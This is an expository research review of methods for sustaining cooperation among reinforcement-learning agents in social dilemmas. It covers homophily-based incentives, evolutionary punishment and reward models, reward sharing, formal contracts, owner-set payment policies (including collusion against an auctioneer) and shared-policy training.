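In the sequential games, each agent learns two sets of value estimates. The first is for ordinary actions and is trained on environment reward plus any incentives received. The second is for choosing whether to reward, punish or do nothing to each of the other agents, and is trained on environment reward minus a deduction for the incentives the agent gives. The deduction is a tenth of the amount an incentive adds to or takes from the recipient's reward. Dong and colleagues left received incentives out of the second set because including them led agents to learn to reward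 one another constantly, regardless of behaviour.

Homophily enters as a third term in training:

0.01 × Σ_j same(i, j) Σ_k [-log π_i(a_j→k)]

Here same(i, j) is 1 if agents i and j have recently behaved alike and 0 otherwise, a_j→k is the incentive that agent j gave agent k, and π_i(a_j→k) is the probability that agent i's network assigns to giving agent k that same incentive. Minimising the term makes agent i copy the incentives that agents similar to it give to everybody else. A clustering algorithm identifies similar agents by sorting them into two to four groups, using features such as how much they harvested and cleaned in the last ten steps.

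Dong and colleagues tested the method in Cleanup with three, five and ten agents and in Harvest with ten, using five runs each. It reached stable cooperation after about 5 million steps. LIO learned three-agent Cleanup within 2 million steps but did less well with more agents. Inequity aversion failed in Harvest. Dong and colleagues say it also oscillated in five-agent Cleanup, but their evidence is a wide confidence interval, which shows that runs differed from one another but not that any single run went up and down.

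Removing the homophily term made the biggest difference. In Cleanup with five and ten agents, the method then did worse than every competing method. In the three-agent game, removing the term made the incentives that cleaners received fluctuate instead of staying steady.

In one five-agent run, between 2 and 3.3 million steps, one agent rewarded the cleaners while others collected apples and gave no rewards, and the group's return went up and down. By 3.9 million steps, three agents were harvesting and two were cleaning, and all the rewards went from harvesters to cleaners.

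This looks like second-order free-riding, but the delay between giving an incentive and benefiting from it could also contribute to the swings, because these agents learn what to give by ordinary Q-learning. Training agents without homophily in a game with one harvester and one cleaner would help separate the two causes, but Dong and colleagues don't report such a test. If incentives still swung in that game, the cause would have to be delay or unstable learning, because there would be nobody to free-ride on.

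### A solution or a built-in similarity?

The best argument for homophily is that the agents learn for themselves that cleaning is good and that cleaners should get rewards. They also divide into harvesters and cleaners, even though they share no parameters apart from the layers that process images. Under homophily, agents in the same role only have to treat others alike, a tendency that Dong and colleagues point out is common in people.

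Proponents of homophily also argue that the alternatives are worse. Some remedies change the game, which leaves cooperation in the original game unexplained. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), for example, lets the return on contributions depend on the mix of strategies. Strategies such as tit-for-tat require an agent to recognise defection, which is hard to learn at the same time as a policy for responding to it. Altruistic punishment creates a new dilemma about who punishes. Homophily, they argue, avoids the last two problems because an agent only has to know who behaves like itself.

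Agents gain by leaving punishment to others, and homophily solves this second-order problem by adding a pressure that doesn't come from reward. In the numerical example, a punisher would still earn 0.063 more by contributing without punishing, but the homophily term outweighs that loss. An agent whose designer left the term out would have no reason to adopt it. Like inequity aversion, homophily is a disposition that serves the group and that the designer gives to every agent. The crucial experiment would exempt one agent from the term and see whether it free-rides, how much it gains, and whether the others keep cooperating. Dong and colleagues didn't run this experiment, since they trained either all the agents with homophily or none of them.

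They build in less similarity than a shared policy would, but it matters more here than their emphasis on independent learning suggests. Every agent has to treat others in its role as good examples of how to spend its own reward.

*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) explicitly makes a stronger version of this assumption. Its agents learn which of several roles earns them the most reward, then reward or punish one another according to a shared table that sets the amount for each pair of roles. No agent can decline to apply the table. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming a metanorm, a norm that everyone must enforce the group's norms. A separate search changes the table at random and keeps changes that raise the group's average payoff minus a penalty for each rule. Under the resulting tables, agents in high-payoff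 roles give rewards to agents in necessary roles with low payoffs.

That result shows that self-interested learners can divide up the work if incentives arrive reliably, but not why any of them would give them. Homophily does let agents give nothing, so it has to overcome their reason for doing so.

### Why evolutionary models are more optimistic

Biologists and economists studied second-order free-riding long before anyone trained agents to reward each other. In a typical evolutionary model, each individual has one strategy from a short list, such as "contribute and punish defectors". Individuals tend to copy others that earn more, so successful strategies spread. The strategies themselves are fixed, and everyone faces the same payoffs and loses the same amount by punishing.

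*Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four strategies as Dong and colleagues. With a contribution of 1, a multiplier of 3 and a payoff of 1 for staying out, the population consists entirely of punishers 86% of the time, even though the punishers spare contributors who don't punish, which should leave them open to free-riding.

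Song and colleagues assume that new strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. Defectors can replace contributors, nonparticipants can replace defectors, and either contributors or punishers can replace nonparticipants. Defectors can't easily replace punishers, and plain contributors can do so only by chance, because the two earn the same when there are no defectors to punish. The population therefore keeps returning to a state where everyone is a punisher, and stays there for a long time.

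Much of the apparent conflict with the learning result comes from what each set of researchers counts and how much exploration they allow. Punishers in Song and colleagues' model almost never meet defectors and plain contributors at once, so they rarely give up payoff to punish while somebody else free-rides on it, whereas learners that keep exploring meet both all the time. The 86% is a share of time, and cooperation still collapses but recovers. The punishment is also stronger, with each punisher giving up 0.3 to take 1 from a defector.

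The optimistic result depends heavily on the option to stay out. When staying out had a negative payoff, punishers nearly vanished in the vast majority of parameter settings that Song and colleagues sampled. The result also depends on whether nonparticipants affect those who take part. If each nonparticipant reduces the common pool by 1, with the other payoffs as before, the population spends 85% of its time with nobody taking part and 13% with everyone punishing.

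The short list of strategies also helps, because it leaves out punishing contributors. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) reviews models that allow it. This can remove the benefit of punishment altogether, often because nonparticipants start punishing contributors. The learning experiments restrict who can be punished less than most evolutionary models do. In the sequential games, Dong and colleagues let agents punish anyone, and in the run they describe, agents near the apples learned to punish those who stood beside the waste without cleaning it.

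### Rewards get more expensive as they succeed

Most of these models contain punishers but no rewarders. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, put both into a Prisoner's Dilemma with plain cooperators and defectors. Punishers and rewarders both cooperate. If y is the share of defectors, and ε_P and ε_R are the costs of punishing and rewarding once, then on average

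punisher's payoff = cooperator's payoff - ε_P y

rewarder's payoff = cooperator's payoff - ε_R (1 - y)

Both punishers and rewarders can therefore lose to cooperators that do neither. A punisher gives up some of its payoff when it meets a defector, and a rewarder does so when it meets a cooperator, so as cooperation spreads, punishers give up less and rewarders give up more.

Using the payoffs from the rest of this report, suppose punishing and rewarding each cost 1.5 and change the recipient's payoff by 1.5. Cooperating beats defecting once punishers and rewarders together make up more than two thirds of the population. If everyone punishes, each player gets -1, and a player that stops punishing still gets -1. If everyone rewards, each player pays 1.5, receives 1.5 and ends up with -1, but a player that stops rewarding gets 0.5. The gain from free-riding on rewards is largest when everybody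 cooperates, which is when free-riding on punishment gains nothing.

The same equations rule out a steady mixture of all four strategies in a large population where anyone can meet anyone. Punishers earn as much as plain cooperators only if there are no defectors, and rewarders do so only if everyone else is a defector. An outside institution can make such a mixture possible by covering part of the punishers' and rewarders' costs, but the two shares it covers must add up to exactly 1. For example, if it covers 30% of the punishers' cost and 70% of the rewarders', defectors make up 30% of the mixture.

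Punishers and rewarders can coexist when players interact only with their neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each playing against its four neighbours and sometimes copying one of them. All four strategies survived together when incentives cost little and had a large effect. Defectors survived in every case. When an incentive cost 0.6 and changed the recipient's payoff by 1 or less, cooperation died out even with an institution's help.

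In simulations, subsidizing players who paid to reward or punish others worked better than subsidizing cooperators in general. Subsidies for punishers raised cooperation the most, while subsidies for cooperators who neither rewarded nor punished did nothing or made matters worse. Punishment kept more players cooperating than reward did, but reward left the population better off, because punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished. The simulations gave reward and punishment the same cost and the same size of effect, so they don't cover cases where one costs much less than the other.

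As in the learning experiments, agents that pay for incentives earn less than otherwise identical agents that don't. This suggests why the incentives in Cleanup kept fluctuating without homophily. Waste never stops accumulating, so the harvesters must keep rewarding the cleaners for as long as they want apples. Even in the stable group of three harvesters and two cleaners, each harvester could avoid paying by leaving it to the other two.

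## What can agents achieve by committing to payments before they play?

A harvester that isn't bound to pay can leave the paying to others. Agents can remove this option by committing to payments before the game starts. They can exchange shares of all their future reward or sign a contract that attaches payments to particular actions, or each agent's owner can fix a rule for what the agent will pay. All of these can make cooperation the best choice for a selfish agent, but they divide the gains very differently, and some can hurt people outside the agreement.

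### How much of its reward can an agent keep?

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study reward exchange, where every agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. They define a game's symmetrical self-interest level as the largest s at which each agent still does best by cooperating, whatever the others do. A high level means that agents need to give away only a small share of their rewards to make cooperation each agent's best choice.

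In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the level is 2/3, and two players that keep equal shares both cooperate when each share is below that limit. Adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the level.

Larger groups have to share more. Suppose there are n players, and each player's cooperation creates a benefit of 2, split equally among the other n - 1. The cooperator gets back only (1 - s)/(n - 1) of that benefit, and the level drops to 2/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for five players and 2/11 for ten. The level can't fall below 1/n in any social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define one, because at that point every agent receives the group's average reward, so whatever raises the total is also best for the agent.

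Equal sharing can be wasteful, because an agent may give reward to others whose actions don't affect it. Willis and colleagues therefore also let each agent give different shares to different agents. Among the arrangements that make cooperation the best choice for everyone, they look for the one that maximizes the smallest share any agent keeps of its own reward. That share is the general self-interest level.

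Suppose the players form a ring, and each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. If each player gives a third of its reward to the player whose cooperation benefits it, everyone can keep 2/3, however large the ring. If players instead shared equally with all the others, each player in a ring of ten would have to give away 9/11 of its reward. When each player's cooperation benefits everybody equally, unequal sharing doesn't help, and each of n players can keep only 2/(n + 1) of its reward.

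A linear program can find the best arrangement, but the number of constraints more than doubles with each extra player. On a laptop, one example took 0.02 seconds with eight players and 86 seconds with seventeen.

Unequal shares can also solve problems that equal shares can't. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the group does best if exactly one player defects. Equal sharing treats the players alike, so it can't determine which one should defect. With unequal shares, defecting becomes the best choice for one particular player and cooperating becomes the best choice for the other two, though each keeps only 3/11 of its own reward.

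Neither kind of sharing guarantees a fair result. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player keeps 80% of its reward and the other keeps 40%, both will cooperate, but the first gets -1.4 and the second gets -0.6. The first does worse because all the rewards in this game are losses and it has the larger share of them. Both still do better than the -2 they would each get if they both defected.

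Whether an agent wants to commit to payments can depend on what it expects its partner to do. In the game of Chicken, defecting is the best reply to a cooperator but the worst to a defector. A player that expects its partner to cooperate anyway would rather defect than give reward away.

### Estimates for Harvest and Cleanup

These calculations start from a table of payoffs, which games like Harvest don't have. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* instead estimates the symmetrical level by training agents on three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Harvest and Cleanup have seven agents each, and the third game has five agents that eat mushrooms.

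Each agent had its own network. The agents trained alone and then in growing groups, without sharing any reward. In Harvest, groups of up to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. The experimenters then gradually lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept, and looked for the largest share at which the selfish agents changed their behavior. The table shows the average total reward over five runs.

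| Share each agent keeps | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. With seven agents, an agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward gives its own reward about two and a half times the weight of any other agent's. A seven-player version of the running Prisoner's Dilemma would have a level of 0.25, so Cleanup is about as hard as that game by this measure.

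The jump in Harvest is large enough to take seriously, but the boundary for Cleanup is less certain. The experimenters chose the largest share whose total was not significantly worse than the best, with a significance threshold of 0.1. In Cleanup, a share of 0.29 counted as significantly worse, with a p-value of 0.06. With the more common threshold of 0.05, it would not have, and the estimate would have been between 0.29 and 0.33.

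The estimates also depend on which strategies the learners found. In Harvest, seven agents that shared their rewards collected less in total than a single agent playing alone. They would all have gained if six of them had stayed out of the way and shared the seventh's rewards. The estimates depend on earlier training too. Agents that had trained only alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own rewards than the estimated level. I read these numbers as the amount of sharing that one kind of learner needed to escape a bad equilibrium.

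Sharing didn't help in the mushroom game, which turned out not to be a social dilemma by the paper's definition. Agents could eat red mushrooms, which rewarded only the eater, or green ones, which rewarded everybody. Eating either type made more of it grow, so even a selfish agent did better in the long run by eating green ones. Learners that started in the full group never discovered this, so the apparent conflict of interests was partly a failure to learn.

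### Agents that learn how much to share

In the D3C method of Gemp and colleagues, agents learn during play how to divide their rewards. Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward and spreading the rest over the others. It then adjusts these shares while its policy learns from the resulting mixture of rewards. Each agent's shares add up to 1, so the exchange creates no extra reward.

The method tries to lower the price of anarchy, which is the total loss at a game's worst equilibrium divided by the smallest total loss possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players lose 4 between them if both defect and 2 if both cooperate, so the price of anarchy is 2. Calculating it for a complex game is impractical, so Gemp and colleagues derive an upper bound that holds for policies near the agents' current ones, and break it into parts that individual agents can estimate.

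Lowering the bound leads to a rule of keeping the current shares while results improve and changing them when results get worse. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries a small random change to its shares for a random number of training steps. If its return falls during the trial, it moves its shares in the opposite direction.

One test of D3C was a traffic network with four drivers, where a new shortcut lengthens every journey from 65 to 80 minutes because everyone takes it. Drivers using D3C got their journeys close to 65 minutes. In the Coin Game, the combined return of D3C agents approached that of agents trained to maximise the combined return, although the D3C agents sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while.

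D3C also beat learners without reward sharing in a five-agent version of Cleanup, a larger game than the restricted version in which ordinary learners had needed no help. Agents trained on the total reward always split into three that ate and two that cleaned, whereas D3C agents took turns and all earned something.

The basic rule adjusts agents' shares when their returns fall, so it leaves the shares alone once two agents have settled into mutual defection, where returns are low but no longer falling. Gemp and colleagues can add a small constant to keep the shares changing. Willis and colleagues also object that D3C may stop short of the best joint result because it weighs the group's loss against the size of the transfers.

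It is also unclear why a selfish agent would use D3C. The agents share rewards because their designers gave them the rule. D3C includes a penalty that pulls each agent back towards keeping its own reward, to make the method more acceptable, but the experiments set that penalty to zero except in the Coin Game.

### Contracts with one proposer

A contract can pay for just the action that matters, whereas reward exchange shares the results of everything an agent does. In the formal contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, one designated agent proposes a contract, which the others accept or reject before play. The contract can set a transfer for each state and combination of actions, as well as a payment on signing. If any agent rejects it, they all play the original game.

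In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player can propose a contract under which any defector pays the other player 1.5, and the second player pays the first 1 on signing. Under these terms both cooperate. The first player gets -1 + 1 = 0, and the second gets -1 - 1 = -2, the same as it would have got without a contract. If the second player might refuse, lowering the signing payment to 0.99 would make it strictly better off accepting.

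The general proof follows the same steps. Other agents will reject any contract that leaves them worse off than the original game would, so the proposer can get at most the highest possible total minus what the others would get without a contract. It can reach that limit by proposing a contract that makes every deviation from the best joint policy unprofitable, and then collecting the whole gain through signing payments. A contract that led to a lower total would leave less for the proposer. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore efficient, meaning that the total reward is as high as possible. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent acts in its own interest at every point in the game, including after a contract has failed.)

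This result is strong, but it relies on strong assumptions. All agents observe the full state, and contracts can impose very large fines. For example, if no single reward exceeds 3 and the discount factor is 0.99, the proof allows fines of up to 300. Also, only one agent can propose contracts. If several can, one may steer the game towards a position in which it can demand more when another agent's turn comes, which can make the outcome inefficient.

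The sole proposer also takes all the gains. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that a designer could make the result fairer by limiting the size of the transfers, but this might lower the total.

### Contracts against gifting

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in five games, with five runs for each setting. The games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game in which cars can make way for an ambulance. They compared contracts against gifting, selfish learning and a central controller that chose all the agents' actions.

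In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached full cooperation at every group size, while agents that could only give gifts earned about as little in total as selfish learners. Contracts also beat gifting in the larger games, except in two-agent Harvest, where selfish learners did best because two agents were too few to exhaust the apples.

Standard reinforcement learning worked in the one-move games but often failed in Harvest and Cleanup. Early in training, agents respond badly to every contract, so a proposer may give up on a good one too soon. The researchers therefore spent most of the training on randomly drawn contracts, so that the agents learned how to act under each one. They then froze this behaviour and trained only the proposals and the decisions to accept.

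While training those decisions, they counted the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. In groups of four or eight, this meant that some agents could not veto a contract, though the theory depends on every agent having a veto. The change made good contracts easier to find, but it also made the results for larger groups weaker evidence that every agent would agree.

The comparison with gifting also measures more than the effect of commitment, because the experimenters wrote the form of each contract by hand and the agents chose only the size of the payment. In Harvest, the contract required an agent to pay if it ate an apple with fewer than four other apples close by. Agents with gifts had to work out which behaviour to reward. It would be fairer to tell the gifting agents when a neighbour had eaten such an apple, or to make the contracting agents discover the rule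 themselves.

### Payments set by the agents' owners

A company that advertises online may use a learning agent to bid in thousands of auctions an hour. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) ask whether the owners of such agents would want them to pay one another. Before play begins, each owner chooses a payment policy, which sets how much its agent pays each of the others after each combination of actions. The agents then play the game repeatedly and learn from their payoffs, including the payments. Each owner cares only about its own long-run average payoff.

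The agents minimise regret, which means that over many rounds each one's average payoff is at least what it would have got by always playing its best single action against the same moves by the others, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero. Many learning algorithms do this, and the agents can use different ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all learn to defect.

Suppose the first owner promises to pay 1.01 if the other agent cooperates. The other agent then cooperates while the first owner's agent still defects, so the first owner gets 0 - 1.01 = -1.01 instead of -2. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both owners to pay nothing. The second owner now gets -1.99, and can raise this to -1 by making the same promise. Both agents then cooperate, the payments cancel, and neither owner can gain more than 0.01 by changing its policy.

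Kolumbus and colleagues give a general condition for when an owner gains by steering the agents to a particular outcome. The total payoff must rise by more than

Σ_j (player j's best possible payoff against the others' actions in the new outcome - player j's current payoff)

where the sum runs over the other players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, steering the agents from mutual defection to the outcome where only the second cooperates raises the total from -4 to -3. Against a defector, the second player's best payoff is -2, which it already gets. The sum is 0, so the first owner gains. If the first owner tried to bring about mutual cooperation by itself, the total would rise by 2. But against a cooperator, the second player could get 0 by defecting, so the sum would also be 2 and the first owner would gain nothing. It takes payments from both sides to make mutual cooperation worthwhile for both.

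Steering agents to the best outcome costs almost nothing if that outcome is already an equilibrium. In a Stag Hunt where hunting alone earns -6, one agent's owner can commit to pay the other owner 8 whenever its own agent forages. Its agent then learns to hunt, because hunting is now better for it whatever the other agent does, and the other agent learns to hunt too. Once both hunt, neither owner pays anything. Gifting in the same game only made joint hunting more likely.

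With two owners, payments cannot leave either one worse off in an equilibrium than it would be without them. If they did, that owner could return every payment it received and stop making its own, which would restore the original game. With three or more owners, one may be unable to undo the payments that the others make to one another.

### When an auctioneer loses

The participants can also gain at the expense of someone outside the payment game. Suppose two bidders repeatedly compete for the same kind of item, which is worth 1 to the first and 0.5 to the second. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If both bid what the item is worth to them, the first wins and pays the auctioneer 0.5.

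Kolumbus and colleagues show how the first owner can reduce this to zero. The owner pays the second agent a tiny amount for bidding zero, and commits to a very large payment if its own agent bids anything other than 1. Its own agent learns to always bid 1. The second agent can't win without overpaying, so it learns to bid zero and collect the small payment. This is an approximate equilibrium between the owners, and a similar one exists for any number of bidders if the two highest values differ. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, so the payments only move the auctioneer's revenue to the first bidder.

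In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the outcome is less extreme but less efficient. Without payments, standard learners settle near a price of 0.5. If only the first owner pays, its best policy is to give the second agent 0.25 whenever that agent bids zero. The first owner's average payoff then rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, and the second's from 0 to 0.25, while the auctioneer's average revenue falls to about 0.10. The second agent wins about 18% of the time, which wastes about 9% of the possible value. In simulations of 100,000 auctions with a common learning algorithm, the results roughly matched these calculations.

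The proof for first-price auctions covers agents that mostly avoid actions with clearly worse past results, a narrower class than all regret-minimising agents. It shows that paying one another nothing is unstable for any number of bidders. With two bidders, both are better off and the auctioneer earns less in every equilibrium of the payment game.

Willis and colleagues make the same point about agreements to share reward, noting that cooperation between companies can be collusion against their customers. A rise in the participants' total reward therefore does not by itself show that payments are good for everybody.

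### Why freely chosen payments can fail

Economists had studied a similar game long before. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), Jackson and Wilkie let players announce binding payments that depend on everyone's actions, and then play. They found that the outcome could be inefficient even when players knew all the payoffs and could make promises at no cost.

A small change to the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Suppose a lone defector gets 0.5 instead of 0. Mutual cooperation still gives the highest total, at -2. But a player can promise the other player just over 1 for cooperating, then defect and get just under -0.5. This works whatever the other player has promised, because the first player can commit to returning those payments. Any agreement on mutual cooperation splits a total of -2, so at least one player gets -1 or less and would do better with this plan.

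With the original payoff of 0, the same plan earns slightly less than -1, so it doesn't beat an equal split. The cooperative equilibrium between the two owners therefore holds in the running example, but any higher payoff for defecting against a cooperator would eliminate it.

Kolumbus and colleagues put an upper limit on payments, which lets one player win this contest. In the changed game, the first owner can commit to pay the maximum whenever its own agent cooperates. The second owner can refund that payment but can't pay more, so the first agent keeps defecting. The second owner's best option is then to let its agent accept slightly more than 1 for cooperating. The two get about -0.5 and -2, a total of -2.5, which is far better than the -4 of mutual defection but still short of -2. The example that opens their paper has equilibria of this kind, in which one agent pays the other to cooperate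 but defects itself.

This result is compatible with the efficiency theorem for contracts because the rules are different. A formal contract changes the payoffs only if everyone consents, and only one agent can propose it. In Jackson and Wilkie's game, each player changes the payoffs without needing the other's consent, and does so to gain an advantage over the other. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) bring back consent by having players build up their promises in small, capped steps that continue only while everyone agrees. They prove that this procedure can reach efficient outcomes that leave every player better off than in the original equilibrium.

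### What someone has to enforce

Reward exchange needs an agreement that lasts for the whole game and a currency that all agents value equally. It also requires measuring each agent's reward, but not watching what the agents do or deciding which actions count as cooperation. Willis and colleagues leave the means of enforcement open, but mention legal contracts, code that makes payments automatically, and agents that can inspect one another's programs before playing.

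D3C lets agents keep changing their shares, but each agent has to announce its true reward at every step and train on the prescribed mixture of rewards. In practice the designer enforces this by building all the agents.

Formal contracts need more supporting infrastructure than the other methods. The environment enforced them in the experiments, but agents with different owners would need an outside party that could see enough of the game to apply the terms.

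Payment policies have to stay fixed while the agents learn, but a regret-minimising agent gives its owner some protection against broken promises. Suppose the second agent loses 1 per round by cooperating, and the first owner pays it 1.5 per round to cooperate but stops after 1,000 rounds. By then, cooperating has earned the second agent 500 more than defecting would have. Each unpaid round reduces that lead by 1, so an agent that compares past totals might cooperate for 500 more rounds before it switches. Over all 1,500 rounds, the payments would then average 1 per round, which exactly covers the second agent's loss from cooperating.

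In the auctions, the bidders need a way to pay one another that the auctioneer can't block, and a regulator would want to prevent these payments, not enforce them. Kolumbus and colleagues point out that some markets already have such payments. On blockchains, where there is little regulation, trading programs pay to have their transactions carried out first. Some of the strategies this makes possible would be illegal in traditional markets.

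## What follows from assuming that all agents share one policy?

Contracts and payments alter the incentives of an agent that could change its behaviour while the others keep theirs. If all the agents run the same policy, none of them can defect unless the others do too, so cooperation might not need a payment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this removes the dilemma, because each agent gets more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. Whether sharing a policy affects what the agents learn depends on how their training treats the copies.

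### Two slopes in one game

Suppose the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the first player expects

-2 - p + 2q

If a player raises its probability of cooperating, p, while the other player's probability, q, stays fixed, its payoff falls with slope -1. If both players run the same policy, q equals p, so the payoff is -2 + p and rises with slope +1. For instance, when both cooperate half the time, each expects -1.5. If one player alone moves to 60%, it expects -1.6, but if both move to 60%, each expects -1.4.

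If q rises by k for every unit that p rises, the slope is -1 + 2k. Separate players have k = 0 and copies have k = 1. Cooperation raises a player's payoff when k is above 1/2, so the players don't have to be exact copies.

Sharing a policy helps less in some other games. In the Stag Hunt where hunting alone pays -6, a player gains by hunting more often only if its partner hunts with probability above 7/8. Two copies that each hunt with probability h have an expected payoff of 8h² - 7h + 1 each, which rises with h once h is above 7/16. Copies that start at 50% and follow the gradient of this payoff end up hunting together, while separate learners that start there end up foraging. But copies that start at 40% still end up foraging, although joint hunting would pay each of them twice as much as foraging.

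Copies also have trouble dividing work. Suppose two agents in Escape Room have only one move. If they run the same policy and observe the same thing, they can't agree that one will pull the lever and the other will go to the door. The best they can do is for each to choose between the lever and the door at random with equal probability. Their combined reward then averages 3.5, compared with 9 if they could take different roles. To do better, the policy needs an input that differs between the agents, such as their position or an identifying number.

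### What payments do to copies

Now suppose that each player pays the other t for cooperating. The first player expects

-2 - p + 2q + tp - tq

If only p changes, the slope is t - 1, so a payment above 1 makes cooperation worthwhile, as before. If both players change together, the two payment terms cancel and the slope is +1 for every t. The payment only changes how the gain from cooperation is divided. Without it, the cooperator loses 1 and its partner gains 2. With a payment of 1.5, each gains 0.5. The total gain is 1 in both cases, and two copies that change together respond to that total.

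The zero-sum gifts of Wang and colleagues cancel in the same way. If every agent gives the same amount, each gets back what it gave. Gifting helped in their Stag Hunt model because givers lost reward, but copies that change together would lose none. They would have no reason to stop giving, and the size of the gift would not affect whether they learn to hunt.

Gifts from a separate budget don't cancel, because they add new reward. The table compares the slopes for the probability of cooperating.

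| Payment to each player | One player changes alone | Both change together |
|---|---|---|
| None | -1 | +1 |
| t for cooperating, out of the other's reward | t - 1 | +1 |
| t for cooperating, from a budget | t - 1 | t + 1 |
| t whatever it does, from a budget | -1 | +1 |

The last kind of gift raises everyone's return without giving anyone a new reason to cooperate. With t = 1.5, two copies that always defect and always give each get -0.5, more than the -1 they would get by cooperating without gifts. An experimenter who counted gifts as part of the return could mistake this for a solution.

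Copies that change together would also learn to give from a budget, because every increase in the probability of giving means each copy also receives more, which raises its return. A separate learner's own return within the episode is unaffected by what it gives.

### Why shared parameters still lead to defection

Researchers often train a single network on the experience of all the agents, because this needs less data than training many. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, show that the usual update to such a network doesn't follow the positive slope, even though every update changes all the agents at once.

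The update is an ordinary policy gradient, calculated for each agent from its own actions and rewards, then averaged over the agents. It never connects one agent's action with another agent's reward. Vadori and colleagues prove that, on average, the result is the same as picking one agent at random and improving its return while the others keep the current policy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player therefore contributes a slope of -1, so the average is also -1. If p is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the update lowers p to 0.4. If only one player had changed, its payoff would have risen from -1.5 to -1.4. But both players receive the new parameters, so each player's payoff falls to -1.6. Further updates keep lowering p in the same way until both copies always defect.

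Vadori and colleagues call the end point of such training a shared equilibrium, meaning a policy that no single agent could improve on, on average, if all the others kept using it. They compare this to entering a program in a chess match before a coin toss decides who plays white, so the program has to play both sides well. Similarly, a shared policy can serve agents of different types, because the network receives each agent's type as an input. Vadori and colleagues used this to simulate a market in which 5 to 10 merchants ran the same network but differed in their access to customers and their tolerance for holding stock.

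They also give a condition under which training reaches a shared equilibrium, or comes within a chosen margin of one. Some bounded measure of skill must rise by at least a minimum amount whenever a new policy does clearly better against the old one than the old one does against itself. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, with defection as the skill. A player that lowers its probability of cooperating from p to p′ against a partner that stays at p gains exactly p - p′. If every update must gain more than 0.1, training ends after fewer than ten updates, close to full defection.

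Cooperation is still possible when the game is repeated, because a policy that answers defection with defection can be a best reply to itself. Payments also still matter when agents share parameters, because the usual update follows the slope for one player changing while the other stays fixed. A zero-sum payment of 1.5 for cooperating changes that slope from -1 to +0.5, just as it does for separate networks. The payments cancel only if the training method accounts for both copies changing.

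### Differentiating through both copies

Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, use an update that does account for this. Their agent plays against a copy of itself, and the update is

R_1 × Σ_t [∇ log π(a_t) + ∇ log π(b_t)]

where R_1 is the first player's return, a_t is its action at step t, and b_t is the action of the copy. The usual update for the first player has only the first term, which contributes -1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The second contributes +2, because the copy's cooperation raises the first player's payoff by 2. The sum is the positive slope.

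Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game this update points in the same direction as training both copies on the sum of their rewards. The agent and its copy benefit equally from each other's cooperation, so counting the benefit the agent receives also counts the benefit it provides. In a zero-sum game, the update is zero because the copies' rewards always add up to zero.

Each agent's objective looks selfish, but when all agents share one policy, the training maximizes social welfare. This solves the dilemma by assumption. Used alone, training on the joint return can also teach an agent to cooperate unconditionally, which a partner with a different policy could exploit.

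For this reason, Aghajohari and colleagues use the update only as a supplement. Their main method trains the agent against a "detective", an opponent that estimates how the agent will react and tries to choose the best reply for itself. The agent then adjusts its policy to influence the detective's choices. In a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, agents trained with both methods learned tit-for-tat. Agents trained only against the detective learned to defect in the first round and copy their opponent after that, so two of them playing each other would defect in every round.

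The same pattern appeared in the Coin Game, where agents trained only against the detective did not cooperate with their own copies. With the self-play update added, an agent playing its copy got an average return of 0.33, compared with 0.34 for two agents that always cooperate. Agents trained with POLA, a successor to LOLA, got 0.23. The new method had only three training runs and POLA had six, but self-play made a difference in both games, which suggests that agents trained to influence a rational opponent don't automatically cooperate with their own copies.

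### How exploration affects a shared policy

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents on a grid with a single deep Q-network. At each step, every agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours, using the same action against all of them. Each agent observed only its own last action and those of its neighbours. It received 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + D for defecting alone and -D for cooperating alone, with D between 0.10 and 0.40. Adding 2 to every payoff in the running Prisoner's Dilemma gives the same form with D = 1, so agents in all of these games gained less by defecting.

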